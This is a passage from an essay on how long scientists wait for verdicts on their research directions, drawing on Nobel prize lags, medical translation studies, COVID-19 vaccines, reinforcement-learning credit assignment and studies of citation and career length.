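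Writing the original papers took up almost none of the 48 years between the prediction of the Higgs boson in 1964 and its detection in 2012. Higgs was 35 when he published his paper and 83 when the particle was detected. Robert Brout, who wrote another of the papers with François Englert, had died the year before. For theorists of their generation, final confirmation came too late to influence which problems they worked on next.

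Other evidence for the Higgs mechanism came long before the particle was found. In the late 1960s Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam built the mechanism into a theory that unites electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force. The theory won a Nobel Prize in 1979, and in 1983 experimenters at CERN found the heavy particles it predicted, with about the right masses. By then physicists had good reason to think that something like the mechanism was at work, although they couldn't yet tell whether the simplest version was correct. The theorists who proposed the mechanism learned that their idea was fruitful within about fifteen years, but had to wait 48 years to learn that the particle existed.

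Biologists can face a milder form of the same problem. Shoba (2026), in *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries*, tells how Peter Hegemann began studying a light-sensitive alga in the 1980s. The alga responded to light so quickly that he suspected that a single protein both detected the light and let electric charge through the cell membrane. He could not isolate the protein to check. Around 2001, gene sequences from the alga became available, and he found two candidate genes. His colleague Georg Nagel put them into frog eggs, shone light on the eggs and measured a current. The test was fairly quick once somebody had produced the sequences.

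### An experiment that takes half a career

Sometimes scientists must build the instrument themselves. Francis Halzen, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to use Antarctic ice to detect neutrinos, nearly massless particles that pass through almost everything. When a neutrino hits an atom in the ice, the collision can produce a charged particle that gives off blue light, which sensors frozen into the ice can detect. IceCube's page *Francis Halzen* dates his paper with John Learned on detecting neutrinos in deep polar ice to 1988. Halzen has recalled that the detector was once just a "cute" idea, according to WIPAC's *Prof. Francis Halzen honored with the 2026 APS Medal*.

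Three years later, Halzen and his collaborators reported that they had detected muons, another kind of particle, through the light they produced in polar ice, an early sign that the method could work. The full detector, IceCube, was not complete until 2010, and in 2013 the team published its first evidence of high-energy neutrinos from deep space. Twenty-two of the 25 years between proposal and discovery passed before the detector was complete.

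Halzen also worked on other questions. He has more than 1,000 publications, and his list of selected publications includes theoretical papers from 1978 and 1985, before the Antarctic proposal. A long project can leave room for shorter ones. Many younger colleagues had less time, however. A doctoral student who joined in 1998 and left after five years would have been gone for a decade when the discovery came.

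In *The worry was that I was totally out of my league*, Turner (2026) presents Halzen as having bet his career on these particles. Halzen seems less sure that it was a bet. On Wisconsin's *Francis Halzen's Big Idea* recounts that when a girl asked him how much courage it had taken, he replied that such things are not planned. Reporters seek out the scientists whose long projects succeeded, so we can't learn from stories like this one how often 25 years of work end with nothing.

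### What the Nobel lag measures

Nobel Prizes offer a longer record of late recognition. Becattini and colleagues looked up when each science laureate had published the prize-winning work, using the Nobel Foundation's website and, where that was unclear, publication lists and biographies. They plotted the gap between publication and prize against the year of the award, $t$, and fitted an exponential curve:

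$$\Delta(t)=c\,e^{\alpha t}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap in years, $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is the rate at which the gap grows. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.012 a year for physics and 0.008 for both chemistry and medicine. At those rates the gap doubles in about 58 years in physics and 87 in the other two fields. A straight line fitted less well because the gap grew faster over time.

The change is easy to see without the curve. The table gives the approximate shares of prizes awarded within ten years of the discovery and after more than twenty years.

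| Field | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | Over 20 years, before 1940 | Over 20 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

More recent counts also show a long wait for a Nobel Prize. A 2023 analysis in Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* found an average wait over the previous decade of 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine, with physics in between. A 2024 count in Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* found an average of only about 20 years, but it covers the prizes since they began, including the quick awards of the early twentieth century. In physics, the gaps ranged from one year to 61. Shoba notes that all three science prizes of 2026 went to work that was two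 to four decades old.

A prize can come long after other scientists have accepted a discovery. Halzen won in October 2026, but he had heard that he was among the favourites ever since the 2013 publication, according to AsiaOne's *Scientist who hunts mysterious ghost particles in Antarctic ice wins Nobel Prize* (2026). His feedback delay was therefore about 25 years, not the 38 between the proposal and the prize. Higgs, by contrast, received his prize only a year after the particle was discovered.

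The wait also depends on the committees' rules, which let a prize honour at most two discoveries and three people in a year. If important discoveries come faster than that, a queue forms and the wait grows even if scientists recognise each discovery at once. Becattini and colleagues reject this explanation, arguing that a committee would hardly keep the greatest discoveries waiting while it honoured lesser ones, and that recent decades don't seem to have produced more advances on the scale of relativity. They conclude that breakthroughs in fundamental science are becoming rarer. Their conclusion depends heavily on their judgement of which discoveries are exceptional, and it's impossible to tell from the dates alone whether the queue is growing or new breakthroughs are scarce. The rising Nobel lag is therefore poor evidence that scientists now wait longer to learn whether they chose well.

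Some prizes come quickly. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2020, eight years after they developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR–Cas9. The prize probably came sooner because other biologists could try the tool in their own laboratories without waiting for a new instrument.

### Seventeen years from research to practice

People who work on health policy often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. This lag matters to funders because the longer it is, the lower the return on research. One British estimate put the health return on cardiovascular research at 9% a year, assuming a lag of 17 years. The estimate rose to 13% with a lag of 10 years and fell to 6% with a lag of 25 years.

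Morris and colleagues traced the 17-year figure to several calculations that measured different things. Balas and Boren combined studies of separate stages to get an average of 17 years from original research to use in practice. One stage had a range of 6 to 13 years, and including that range makes their estimate 17 to 23 years. Grant and colleagues started from five advances in newborn care and followed citations back through four generations of papers. This took them back 13 years for artificial surfactant (a substance that helps premature lungs to open), 21 years for intravenous feeding and 17 years for the other three advances. Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market, with an average of 12.

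The estimates may agree partly because longer lags are hard to measure. Morris and colleagues suggest that the limits of citation indexes, other records and people's memories cause this difficulty, which would put a ceiling on all such estimates. The 23 papers are also hard to combine. Some measure from a patent or an ethics approval and others from a publication. Many stop at a guideline or a regulator's approval, and only one continues to implementation in practice. Few report how widely individual cases vary.

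Use in practice isn't always evidence that a treatment works. Doctors gave lidocaine preventively to heart-attack patients for 25 years without evidence that it was effective. A researcher who took their enthusiasm as proof that the drug worked would have been misled.

In 2008, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues worked backward from treatments that at least one study with 1,000 or more citations had claimed to be effective. They looked for the first publication or patent that described each treatment. The median gap was 24 years, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from 14 to 44 years, according to the extracts in Science-Based Medicine's *the life cycle of translational research*. When they dated each discovery from the first drug of the same class, the median rose to 27 years.

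The 24-year figure includes both treatments that developed slowly and old substances about which new claims were made. The median was 44 years for treatments that later studies contradicted or found to be weaker than first reported, and 17 years for the rest. Vitamin E and oestrogens had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s credited them with implausibly large benefits. Researchers had not spent those decades working towards these claims, so the 44-year median is weak evidence of how long a scientist must wait for an answer.

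#### Most directions never reach patients

All these estimates work backwards from successes. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) instead followed 101 papers from 1979 to 1983 that described a technology as clearly promising for treating or preventing disease. By October 2002, 27 of the technologies had been tested in at least one published randomised trial, and 19 of those had produced a favourable result. Five were licensed for clinical use, and doctors used only one of them extensively.

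The scientists behind the other papers often received no announcement that a technology had failed. A deadline may be the best substitute. A technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. Someone could probably have drawn a conclusion after about a decade, though only by treating the lack of a published study as evidence.

Weber (2013), in *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, roughly measured how long biomedical research takes to reach human research by following chains of citations forward from each paper to one purely about humans. About 38% of papers on cells or molecules eventually led to one, after an average of 8.7 years. For animal research, the figures were 20% and 10.4 years. His citation data covered only part of the literature, so the true shares are probably higher. A finding cited in human research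 is also still far from being a treatment, and Weber treats the years as a lower bound on the time to clinical use.

### Where the years go

In *How long does biomedical research take?* (2015), Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues reconstructed seven case histories in heart disease and mental health to find out which stages cause the delay. They measured from when researchers had defined a clear treatment and selected it for testing to when Britain began a national effort to introduce it. They counted a stage as over when the next one began, even if the earlier work continued. The table shows five of their cases, in years, and some of the dates are estimates.

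| Treatment | Discovery to first human study | First human study to start of large trial | To first research review | To first policy statement | To national use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug | 3 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Olanzapine, an antipsychotic | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Screening for swelling of the main abdominal artery | 0 | 6 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
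| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 15 | – | 12 | 12 | 10 | 49 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 17 | – | 23 | 0 | 8 | 48 |

The two talking therapies did not go through the same sequence of trials as the drugs, so their third interval is measured from the first human research. They took about twice as long as the drugs. Drug companies had a strong commercial reason to move quickly once human testing began, while few people had a comparable incentive to speed up a therapy. Even after policymakers endorsed cognitive behavioural therapy, the health service lacked trained therapists to provide it.

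Some of this time was well spent. Screening finds swollen arteries that would never have burst, and surgery to repair them is dangerous, so researchers needed a large trial to find out whether screening did more good than harm. Other delays occurred because the relevant institutions did not yet exist. Britain's guideline body, NICE, began work only in 1999, so official responses to earlier studies could take a long time. Hanney and colleagues found more of the avoidable delays in the discovery stage, including with amlodipine and both uses of the therapy. They add that a delay that looks inexplicable in hindsight may have been reasonable at the time, because nobody yet knew which candidate deserved priority.

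How long a scientist must wait to learn from a choice depends on what they want to know. A scientist could learn from the trials whether amlodipine lowered blood pressure, years before there was any policy on it, but had to wait nearly all of the 23 years to learn whether patients across the country would benefit. Much of that time went into reviews and policy, which depended little on the scientist's original judgement.

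Cancer medicine now seems to move faster, at least at the end of the process. Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues (2025), in *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates*, examined 22 treatments that were new to German cancer guidelines in 2022–2024. The recommendation came about nine years after the first human trial on average, and 20.8 years after it in the longest case. Guideline groups took an average of 1.7 years to act on a published phase III trial, a large trial that compares treatments, and three years when they had only smaller, earlier trials. In a few cases they recommended a treatment before the trial results were published. These figures exclude the laboratory work before the first human trial and every treatment that failed.

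### The COVID-19 vaccines

The speed of Covid-19 vaccine development suggests that delays of this kind do not come mainly from the nature of research. Vaccines had previously taken more than ten years on average, and around 90% of candidates failed. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna began testing a vaccine in people about two months later. On 2 December, less than eleven months after the sequence appeared, British regulators authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech.

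Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020), in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, described the acceleration while it was under way. Public money and donations covered much of the financial risk, so developers could begin one phase of testing before the previous one had ended and prepare factories before they knew whether a vaccine worked. Regulators discussed trial designs with developers during the work. Ethics committees and funders gave priority to COVID-19 projects when lockdowns had stopped much other research. An Australian laboratory that tested vaccines in animals shortened a stage that normally took one or two years to a couple of months. The spread of the disease also helped speed up trials, because a vaccine trial can't produce a result until enough volunteers have been infected and fallen ill.

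In January 2020, the developers could build on years of earlier research. Sarah Gilbert's team at the University of Oxford already had a vaccine platform, a delivery system that can carry material from different viruses, and had used it against MERS, another coronavirus. Hanney and colleagues note that Gilbert's relevant research began well before the pandemic. The vaccines from Moderna and from Pfizer and BioNTech use messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein. Katalin Karikó had worked on messenger RNA as a possible medicine since about 1990, and in 2005 she and Drew Weissman published a way to stop it from provoking a harmful immune reaction.

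The length of the delay depends on which choice we judge. A scientist who decided in January 2020 to use an existing platform against the new virus knew within a year whether it worked. Karikó, who had chosen messenger RNA itself, waited about thirty years to see it protect people on a large scale. The emergency showed that money and priority can remove much of the waiting between stages, and that research built on mature tools can produce a clear result quickly. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could have shortened the earlier decades in the same way, since nobody knew then which platform the world would need.

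### Delays by field and type of verdict

Feedback in machine learning is relatively fast. A small experiment can produce results within hours, and Olah estimates that testing an idea often takes months. But a researcher who develops a medical application still has to wait for data from patients.

The table lists the main delays, but their starting points differ, so a longer delay in one row doesn't necessarily mean a slower field. Marta's work on batteries is probably closest to the row for manufactured products. That row relies on an American study of products from 1975 to 1985, which Morris and colleagues include in their review.

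| Field | Starting point | What the researcher learns | Typical delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Start of a small experiment | Whether it worked | Hours to days | General experience |
| Machine learning | Start of work on an idea | Whether the idea works | Often months | Olah |
| AIDS trials | Registration | The trial's result | 2.6 years to completion (median) | Morris and colleagues |
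| AIDS trials | Registration | The published result | 5.5 years (median) | Morris and colleagues |
| Manufactured products | Academic research | Whether a product reaches the market | About 7 years | Morris and colleagues |
| Cancer treatment | First human trial | Whether guidelines recommend it | 9 years (average) | Borchert and colleagues |
| Medicine | First description of a treatment | Whether a very highly cited study claims a benefit | 24 years (median) | Science-Based Medicine |
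| Heart disease and mental health | Definition of a treatment or policy | Whether Britain adopts it nationally | 18 to 54 years | Hanney and colleagues |
| Neutrino astronomy | Proposal of a detector in polar ice | Whether it finds cosmic neutrinos | 25 years (one case) | IceCube, AsiaOne |
| Particle physics | Theory of the Higgs mechanism | Whether the particle exists | 48 years (one case) | Becattini and colleagues |

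## Why a verdict rarely shows which decision earned it

By year 8 Marta has her verdict on the sulphides, but she still has to decide what to learn from it. The second premise of the argument from slow feedback is that verdicts on research directions are noisy and confounded. If so, a shorter wait would solve only part of her problem, because even a scientist who received every verdict the next morning could credit or blame the wrong decision.

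### From game-playing programs to credit assignment

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described what he called the basic credit-assignment problem. A chess program makes a vast number of internal decisions, but the game gives it only one result, a win, a loss or a draw. Minsky shared the computer scientist Allen Newell's doubt that this result contains enough information for a program to learn anything in a reasonable time. A programmer could give each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, but Minsky thought this would work only if the decisions were largely independent of one another.

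Minsky's example of a failure was Richard Friedberg's machine for writing computer programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions to do very simple tasks, such as combining two bits. Whenever a program succeeded, each of its instructions became more likely to appear again. The machine learned some tasks, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky's explanation was that an instruction is useful only in combination with others, so it made no sense to reward instructions one at a time. Research decisions can depend on each other in the same way. An ambitious problem may be a good choice with a patient student but a bad one with a student who needs a paper within a year.

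Newell's remedy was to break the task into subgoals and reward the program for reaching each one. Arthur Samuel's checkers program scored a position directly, scored it again after looking several moves ahead, and learned from the difference, so it could learn at every move without finishing the game. In 1983 Andrew Barto and colleagues built a system for balancing a pole on a moving cart. One component learned from occasional failure signals how to evaluate the system's decisions from moment to moment. Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), explored this approach systematically. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) presented the general theory. Sutton's methods learn from the difference between one prediction and the next, rather than between a prediction and the actual outcome, as conventional methods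 do.

### Two ways to learn from five decisions

Suppose Marta made five decisions in her project. She chose the sulphides, hired a student, switched to a new synthesis, sent samples to an outside laboratory and gave a talk. The verdict is a score from 0 to 100. For each decision, she keeps an estimate of the final score to expect after making that decision, and every estimate starts at 50. Suppose also, unrealistically, that she can repeat the project many times with the same five decisions, and that it scores 90 each time.

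The Monte Carlo method waits for the final score $G$ and then moves every estimate part of the way towards it:

$$V_k\leftarrow V_k+\alpha\,(G-V_k)$$

Here $V_k$ is the estimate for decision $k$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap that she closes each time. The temporal-difference method doesn't wait. As soon as Marta makes the next decision, she moves the estimate for the previous one towards the estimate for the new one:

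$$V_k\leftarrow V_k+\alpha\,(V_{k+1}-V_k)$$

Only the last decision, the talk, learns from the final score itself. The table shows the estimates when $\alpha$ is one half.

| Projects finished | Monte Carlo, all five decisions | TD: sulphides | TD: student | TD: synthesis | TD: samples | TD: talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
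| 3 | 85 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 70 | 85 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 50 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| 5 | 88.8 | 51.3 | 57.5 | 70 | 82.5 | 88.8 |

So far Monte Carlo looks much better. With temporal differences (TD), the good news moves back one decision per project, so it takes five projects to affect the choice of the sulphides.

Now suppose that in the sixth project a rival publishes the same result a week before Marta's talk, and the score is 10. Monte Carlo cuts all five estimates to about 49, including the one for the sulphides, although choosing them was as good a decision as before. The temporal-difference method cuts only the estimate for the talk. The estimate for the sulphides rises to 54 because it moves towards the estimate for the student. In later projects, some of the low score's effect will reach the estimates for the earlier decisions, but by then the results of those projects will have diluted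 it.

Monte Carlo estimates are unbiased but have high variance. Over enough projects they average out to the right value, but each verdict reflects all the luck that came after the decision. Temporal-difference estimates have lower variance, but they are biased as long as the later estimates they rely on are wrong. A scientist who revises her view of a direction after a promising pilot is making a similar estimate, and her new view can only be as good as her idea of what pilots predict.

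### What delay does to both methods

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* how both methods work less well when the only reward comes at the end. Under temporal-difference learning, the first correction to reach an early decision shrinks exponentially with the number of steps between that decision and the reward. Marta's first correction for the sulphides was $40\times(1/2)^5=1.25$ points. If the project had contained twenty decisions, that correction would have been about 0.00004 points and would not have arrived until the twentieth project. The number of updates needed to remove the bias therefore grows exponentially with the delay. A common remedy, the eligibility trace, passes each surprise straight back to earlier decisions but weakens it at every step. If the surprise keeps 90% of its strength at each step, a decision fifty steps back receives about half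 a percent of the correction.

With Monte Carlo estimation, a random event late in a project adds variance to the estimate for every earlier decision that could have led to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues showed that the number of affected estimates can grow exponentially with the delay, although the growth eventually becomes linear.

These proofs measure delay in steps rather than years, so a project with five decisions counts as short however long it takes. They don't show that an eight-year wait is exponentially worse than a four-year one. They are relevant to Marta because long projects usually involve more decisions, and more chances for luck to affect the result between the first decision and the verdict.

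"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" proposes a method that moves the reward back to the decisions that changed the expected outcome. It proves that this doesn't change which course of action is best, provided that each sequence of decisions keeps the same total reward. The ideal redistribution gives each decision the amount by which it raised or lowered the expected final score. If Marta's expected score was 50 before the project and then 60, 55, 75, 70 and 90 after her five decisions, their credits are +10, −5, +20, −5 and +20. The learner can then judge a decision by averaging its immediate credits, without estimating later rewards.

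RUDDER gets these expectations from a neural network trained on completed runs to predict the final result at every step. In one test, the program had to defuse a bomb and got feedback on its success only at the end. RUDDER learned this task faster than the older methods, and its lead grew as the delay increased. Its advantage was smaller across 52 Atari video games, where it learned faster than a standard method in 32 and more slowly in 20. The clearest gains came in games with long delays.

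*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a simpler version that spreads the final reward evenly over all the steps, much like the equal split Minsky considered.

All these methods depend on repetition. RUDDER's network needs many finished runs to identify which moves matter, and each Atari program trained on 200 million frames of play. Marta can't rerun the years in which she developed the sulphides the way a programmer can restart a game.

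### The direction she didn't take

The verdict Marta received reflects luck and fame as well as her student's execution, her collaborator's equipment and battery funding that came at the right time. A faulty furnace may have produced her best sample by chance, and other chemists may have read the paper because they already knew her name. Having or lacking any of these advantages could make her choice look better or worse than it was.

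Even if she could subtract all of them, she would know only how the sulphides turned out. To judge her choice, she needs to compare that result with what she would have achieved with the other family of electrolytes. If the sulphides scored 90 and the alternative would have scored 95, she succeeded but chose the worse direction. She can look at laboratories that took the alternative, but they had different students, equipment and reputations.

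In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created parallel histories of a music market, which scientists never get to see for their own work. Across two experiments, 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In each experiment, a random fifth of the participants could not see what others had chosen. The rest were randomly assigned to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs, similar participants and no downloads.

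The songs' success differed more between these worlds than between random groups of people who had chosen independently. Popular songs also took a larger share of the downloads. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The researchers measured a song's quality by the independent participants' choices. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. One song came first in one world and fortieth in another, according to Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*.

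In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters inverted the popularity rankings and showed the false figures to new participants. Most songs then became as popular or unpopular as those figures had made them appear.

Scientists probably choose what to cite more carefully than teenagers choose free songs. The median participant listened to only one song, whereas a chemist who builds on Marta's material will soon find out whether it conducts. This makes a verdict on correctness less vulnerable to herding than a verdict on use by peers. But scientists can also see which papers are popular, and citations attract more citations. The experiment doesn't measure how much of Marta's citation count is due to chance, but it does show that chance can have a large effect that can't be detected from a single history. Someone who saw only one world would have found clear favourites and could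 easily have invented reasons for their success.

### How much fame adds

Famous scientists receive more citations, but they may also write better papers. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) studied what happened to old papers when their authors suddenly became more prestigious, to separate the effect of fame from that of quality. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research, had appointed these scientists between 1984 and 2003. The appointment can't have improved a paper that was already in print, so any extra citations must have a cause other than the paper's quality.

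The researchers compared papers that Hughes investigators had published before their appointment with papers by 2,375 scientists who had won early-career prizes in the same fields but were not Hughes investigators. The two papers in each pair had appeared in the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, and listed the scientist in the same position. They had also been cited at nearly the same rate up to the appointment. The researchers found matches for 3,636 of the Hughes investigators' 7,469 earlier papers. They excluded citations by a paper's own authors.

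On average the appointment had only a small effect, with no visible effect for papers two or more years old. Papers from the year before the appointment gained 24 extra citations over the next ten years, enough to move a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st. The matched papers averaged 68 citations in total. The effect was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for papers on newer topics and for those that drew on distant fields.

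Azoulay and colleagues see this as evidence that readers rely on an author's status when they are unsure about a paper's quality. But the Hughes appointment also comes with a large research budget, and better later work could have drawn readers back to the earlier papers. Mazloumian, Eom and colleagues (2011), in *How citation boosts promote scientific paradigm shifts and Nobel Prizes*, found a similar pattern in observational data, with Nobel laureates' earlier papers receiving more citations after their landmark papers were published. Under either explanation, an appointment or a later success could raise the citations of Marta's sulphide paper without making her original choice any better.

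Comparing only the scientists would exaggerate the effect of fame. When Azoulay and colleagues matched investigators with similar scientists and looked at papers written after the appointment, the investigators' papers received about ten more citations each, or 12% more. The difference shrank by more than a third when they also matched the papers by journal. Fame is therefore a modest confounder for most established papers, but a more serious one for recent, unusual work, where a scientist most needs an accurate verdict.

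### Who on the team deserves the credit

Most papers now have several authors, and the verdict on a paper applies to all of them at once. In an extreme case described in Nautilus' *The Problem with Scientific Credit*, the paper that reported the discovery of the W and Z particles had 137 authors, and the Nobel Prize went to the 105th and 126th. Physicists could evidently tell who mattered, but an outsider couldn't have learned it from the author list.

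Shen and Barabási (2014), in *Collective credit allocation in science*, tried to recover this knowledge from citations. Their method collects all the papers that cite a given paper and looks at what else they cite. Each of these other papers counts in proportion to how often it appears alongside the first, and its authors share the credit equally. The first paper counts too, with a weight equal to its number of citations. In symbols, author $i$ receives

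$$c_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the weight of paper $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is author $i$'s share of it.

Suppose Marta and her student wrote a paper that has been cited 40 times, and the citing papers also make 40 references to papers Marta wrote alone. Credit for the joint paper is split equally, so each author gets 20 units. Marta gets another 40 for her own papers, which gives her 60 of the 80 units, or 75%. She would get the same 75% even if the student had come up with the idea and done all the synthesis and measurements.

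The method agreed with the Nobel committees on 51 of 63 prize-winning papers with several authors. One exception was a 1985 paper on cooling atoms with lasers. Steven Chu won the prize for it, but the method gave Arthur Ashkin the largest share of the credit because scientists kept citing the paper together with his earlier work. When the researchers counted only papers published after 1985, Chu's share was larger than Ashkin's. They also found that most laureates' share of the credit rose after the prize. Shen and Barabási say they measure how the community perceives each person's contribution, which may differ from what the person did. Dividing the credit for new papers is even harder, as Xing, Wang and colleagues note in *Solving the cold-start problem in scientific credit allocation*.

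Credit is harder to divide between decisions than between people. Marta and her student can each publish without the other, and the method can use those separate papers to divide credit between them. But nobody cites Marta's switch to a new synthesis separately from her choice of the sulphides, so the method has no similar evidence for those two decisions.

### How many projects it would take

A simple model gives an idea of how weak the evidence from one verdict is. Suppose that ten independent decisions of equal importance explain half the variance in how projects turn out, and luck explains the other half. If each decision contributes a variance of 1, the ten contribute 10, luck contributes another 10, and the total is 20. The correlation between one decision and the outcome is then

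$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{20}}\approx 0.22$$

To find out how many projects Marta would need to detect a correlation of this size, we can use a standard approximation:

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2+3\approx 155$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding the effect if it is real. Marta starts a new research direction every three years, so 155 of them would take her 465 years.

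The number depends on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumptions | Correlation | Projects needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal decisions, half the variance is luck | 0.22 | About 155 |
| The same, but she records all ten decisions and adjusts for the other nine | 0.30 | About 93 |
| Ten equal decisions and no luck, without adjusting | 0.32 | About 76 |
| One decision explains a quarter of the variance by itself | 0.50 | About 29 |

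Luck plays no part in the third row, but Marta still needs 76 projects because the other nine decisions obscure the effect of the one she is interested in. If she had recorded all ten decisions, and their effects added up, she could work out every effect exactly from eleven sufficiently varied projects. But few scientists keep such records, and the effects of decisions often don't add up, as with Friedberg's machine.

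The model may understate how much a scientist can learn about her choice of direction, which probably matters more than most of the other nine decisions. If it does matter more, the last row is the better guide. She can also learn something from a single project without reaching statistical significance, though not much. If everything in the first row follows a bell curve, a decision one standard deviation better than average leads to an above-average outcome about 59% of the time, compared with about 41% for a decision one standard deviation worse than average.

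The model also leaves out the fact that one scientist runs all the projects. Some scientists may do better than others whatever they choose. Comparing across scientists would give Marta more projects to learn from, but it would also make it harder to separate the effects of their choices from differences in their ability.

### When scientists can see why a project failed

A working scientist might object that she has more to go on than the verdict, because she was in the laboratory when the project failed and knows why it did.

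This is a good reply for many failures. If Marta's sulphide turns brown and stops conducting after a day in humid air, she doesn't need 155 projects to identify the cause. She can make two samples from the same batch, keep one dry and compare them the next morning. The dry sample shows her what would have happened without the humidity, a comparison that the verdict on a whole direction never provides. She can repeat the test until luck is an unlikely explanation. Like Newell's subgoals, each small test succeeds or fails on its own, so she doesn't have to wait until the end of the project for a result.

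The causes of other failures are clear without any experiment. A student leaves, a grant runs out, or a start-up explains that the material costs too much to make. Marta can learn from all of these, though she still has to ask whether she could have foreseen them. If she could not have foreseen that the student would leave, the failure isn't evidence that she chose the wrong direction, since the material might have turned out to be excellent if someone else had worked on it.

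Her reply works less well for a verdict on importance. Suppose the chemistry succeeds, the measurements are correct and hardly anyone uses the result. The chemists who ignored her paper won't tell her why. Perhaps the problem didn't matter, the paper came too early, the title was dull or a better-known group published something similar in the same month. Marta can't test these explanations by experiment, because she can't publish the paper again under a different title or five years later. She will probably settle on one of them anyway, and feel as sure of it as Kahneman did about his officer candidates.

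Success is even harder to learn from, because it gives Marta less reason to look for an explanation. If forty groups build on the sulphides, she will remember that the pilot sample conducted well and conclude that she had recognised a good problem, though she would have the same memory if the groups had come for the battery research funding.

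## How many learning loops fit into a career

A scientist who learns little from one verdict could still learn by collecting many. The third premise of the argument from slow feedback is that a career is too short for this. To test that premise, we need to count the verdicts a scientist receives and then ask how much the scientist can learn from them.

### Throughput and depth

Suppose a scientist works for $T$ years, starts $r$ new research directions a year and waits $D$ years for the verdict on each. She starts $rT$ directions in all, but the verdicts on those from her last $D$ years arrive after she retires. The number she receives during her career is her throughput:

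$$\text{throughput}=r(T-D)$$

Throughput doesn't show how often she can build on what she has learned. The verdict on a choice from year 0 can influence a choice in year $D$, whose verdict can influence another in year $2D$, and so on. The number of times she can do this in succession is the depth of her learning:

$$\text{depth}\approx\frac{T}{D}$$

A scientist with a 35-year career, Marta's delay of eight years and a new direction every two years ($r=0.5$) receives $0.5\times 27=13.5$ verdicts, or about 13. She has $rD=4$ directions awaiting verdicts at any time, and she makes her first four choices before she receives any verdict. Her depth is four because each choice in a chain must wait eight years for the verdict on the one before, so she can make these choices only in years 8, 16, 24 and 32. Marta starts a direction every three years, so she would receive only nine verdicts.

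A larger laboratory that starts twice as many directions doubles its throughput to 27, but its depth stays at four. The same would apply to many AI copies working at once. If instead the delay falls from eight years to four, throughput rises only to 15.5, but depth doubles to eight.

One new direction every two years may be too many to assume. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each in the American Physical Society's journals. They linked two of a physicist's papers if both cited the same work, then used an algorithm to find clusters of linked papers. If every cluster of three or more papers counts as a topic, physicists typically had about four in a career. A researcher who tried four directions in 35 years would get only about three verdicts.

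However, these topics seem to be wider than research directions. Zeng and colleagues (2018), in an earlier version of the study, found that a physicist is active in about 1.8 topics a year. If that rate holds over a 35-year career with four topics in all, the average topic lasts about 16 years, long enough to contain several directions. One direction every two years therefore seems possible, though this is probably an overestimate for people who work on long projects.

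Starting new directions more often may also have drawbacks. Zeng and colleagues found that physicists who switched topics more often had fewer citations per paper at every stage of their careers. Those who switched often in their first twelve years also published fewer papers overall. These are only correlations, and some physicists may have switched because their work was already going badly.

### How long careers last

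For scientists who stay until they retire, 35 years is a reasonable estimate of career length. According to Knödlseder (2026), in *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community*, astronomers usually retire 35 to 45 years after their first paper. But advisers usually choose the direction of a doctoral project, so a scientist has fewer years in which she chooses for herself. With 28 such years, she would receive ten verdicts and have a depth of three.

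Most people who publish research stop much sooner. Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying attrition in science*, followed 142,776 scientists from 38 OECD countries who first published in 2000. About a third had stopped publishing within five years, half within ten and two thirds within nineteen. Of the 232,843 who started in 2010, 53% had stopped within eight years, which is how long Marta waits for her first verdict.

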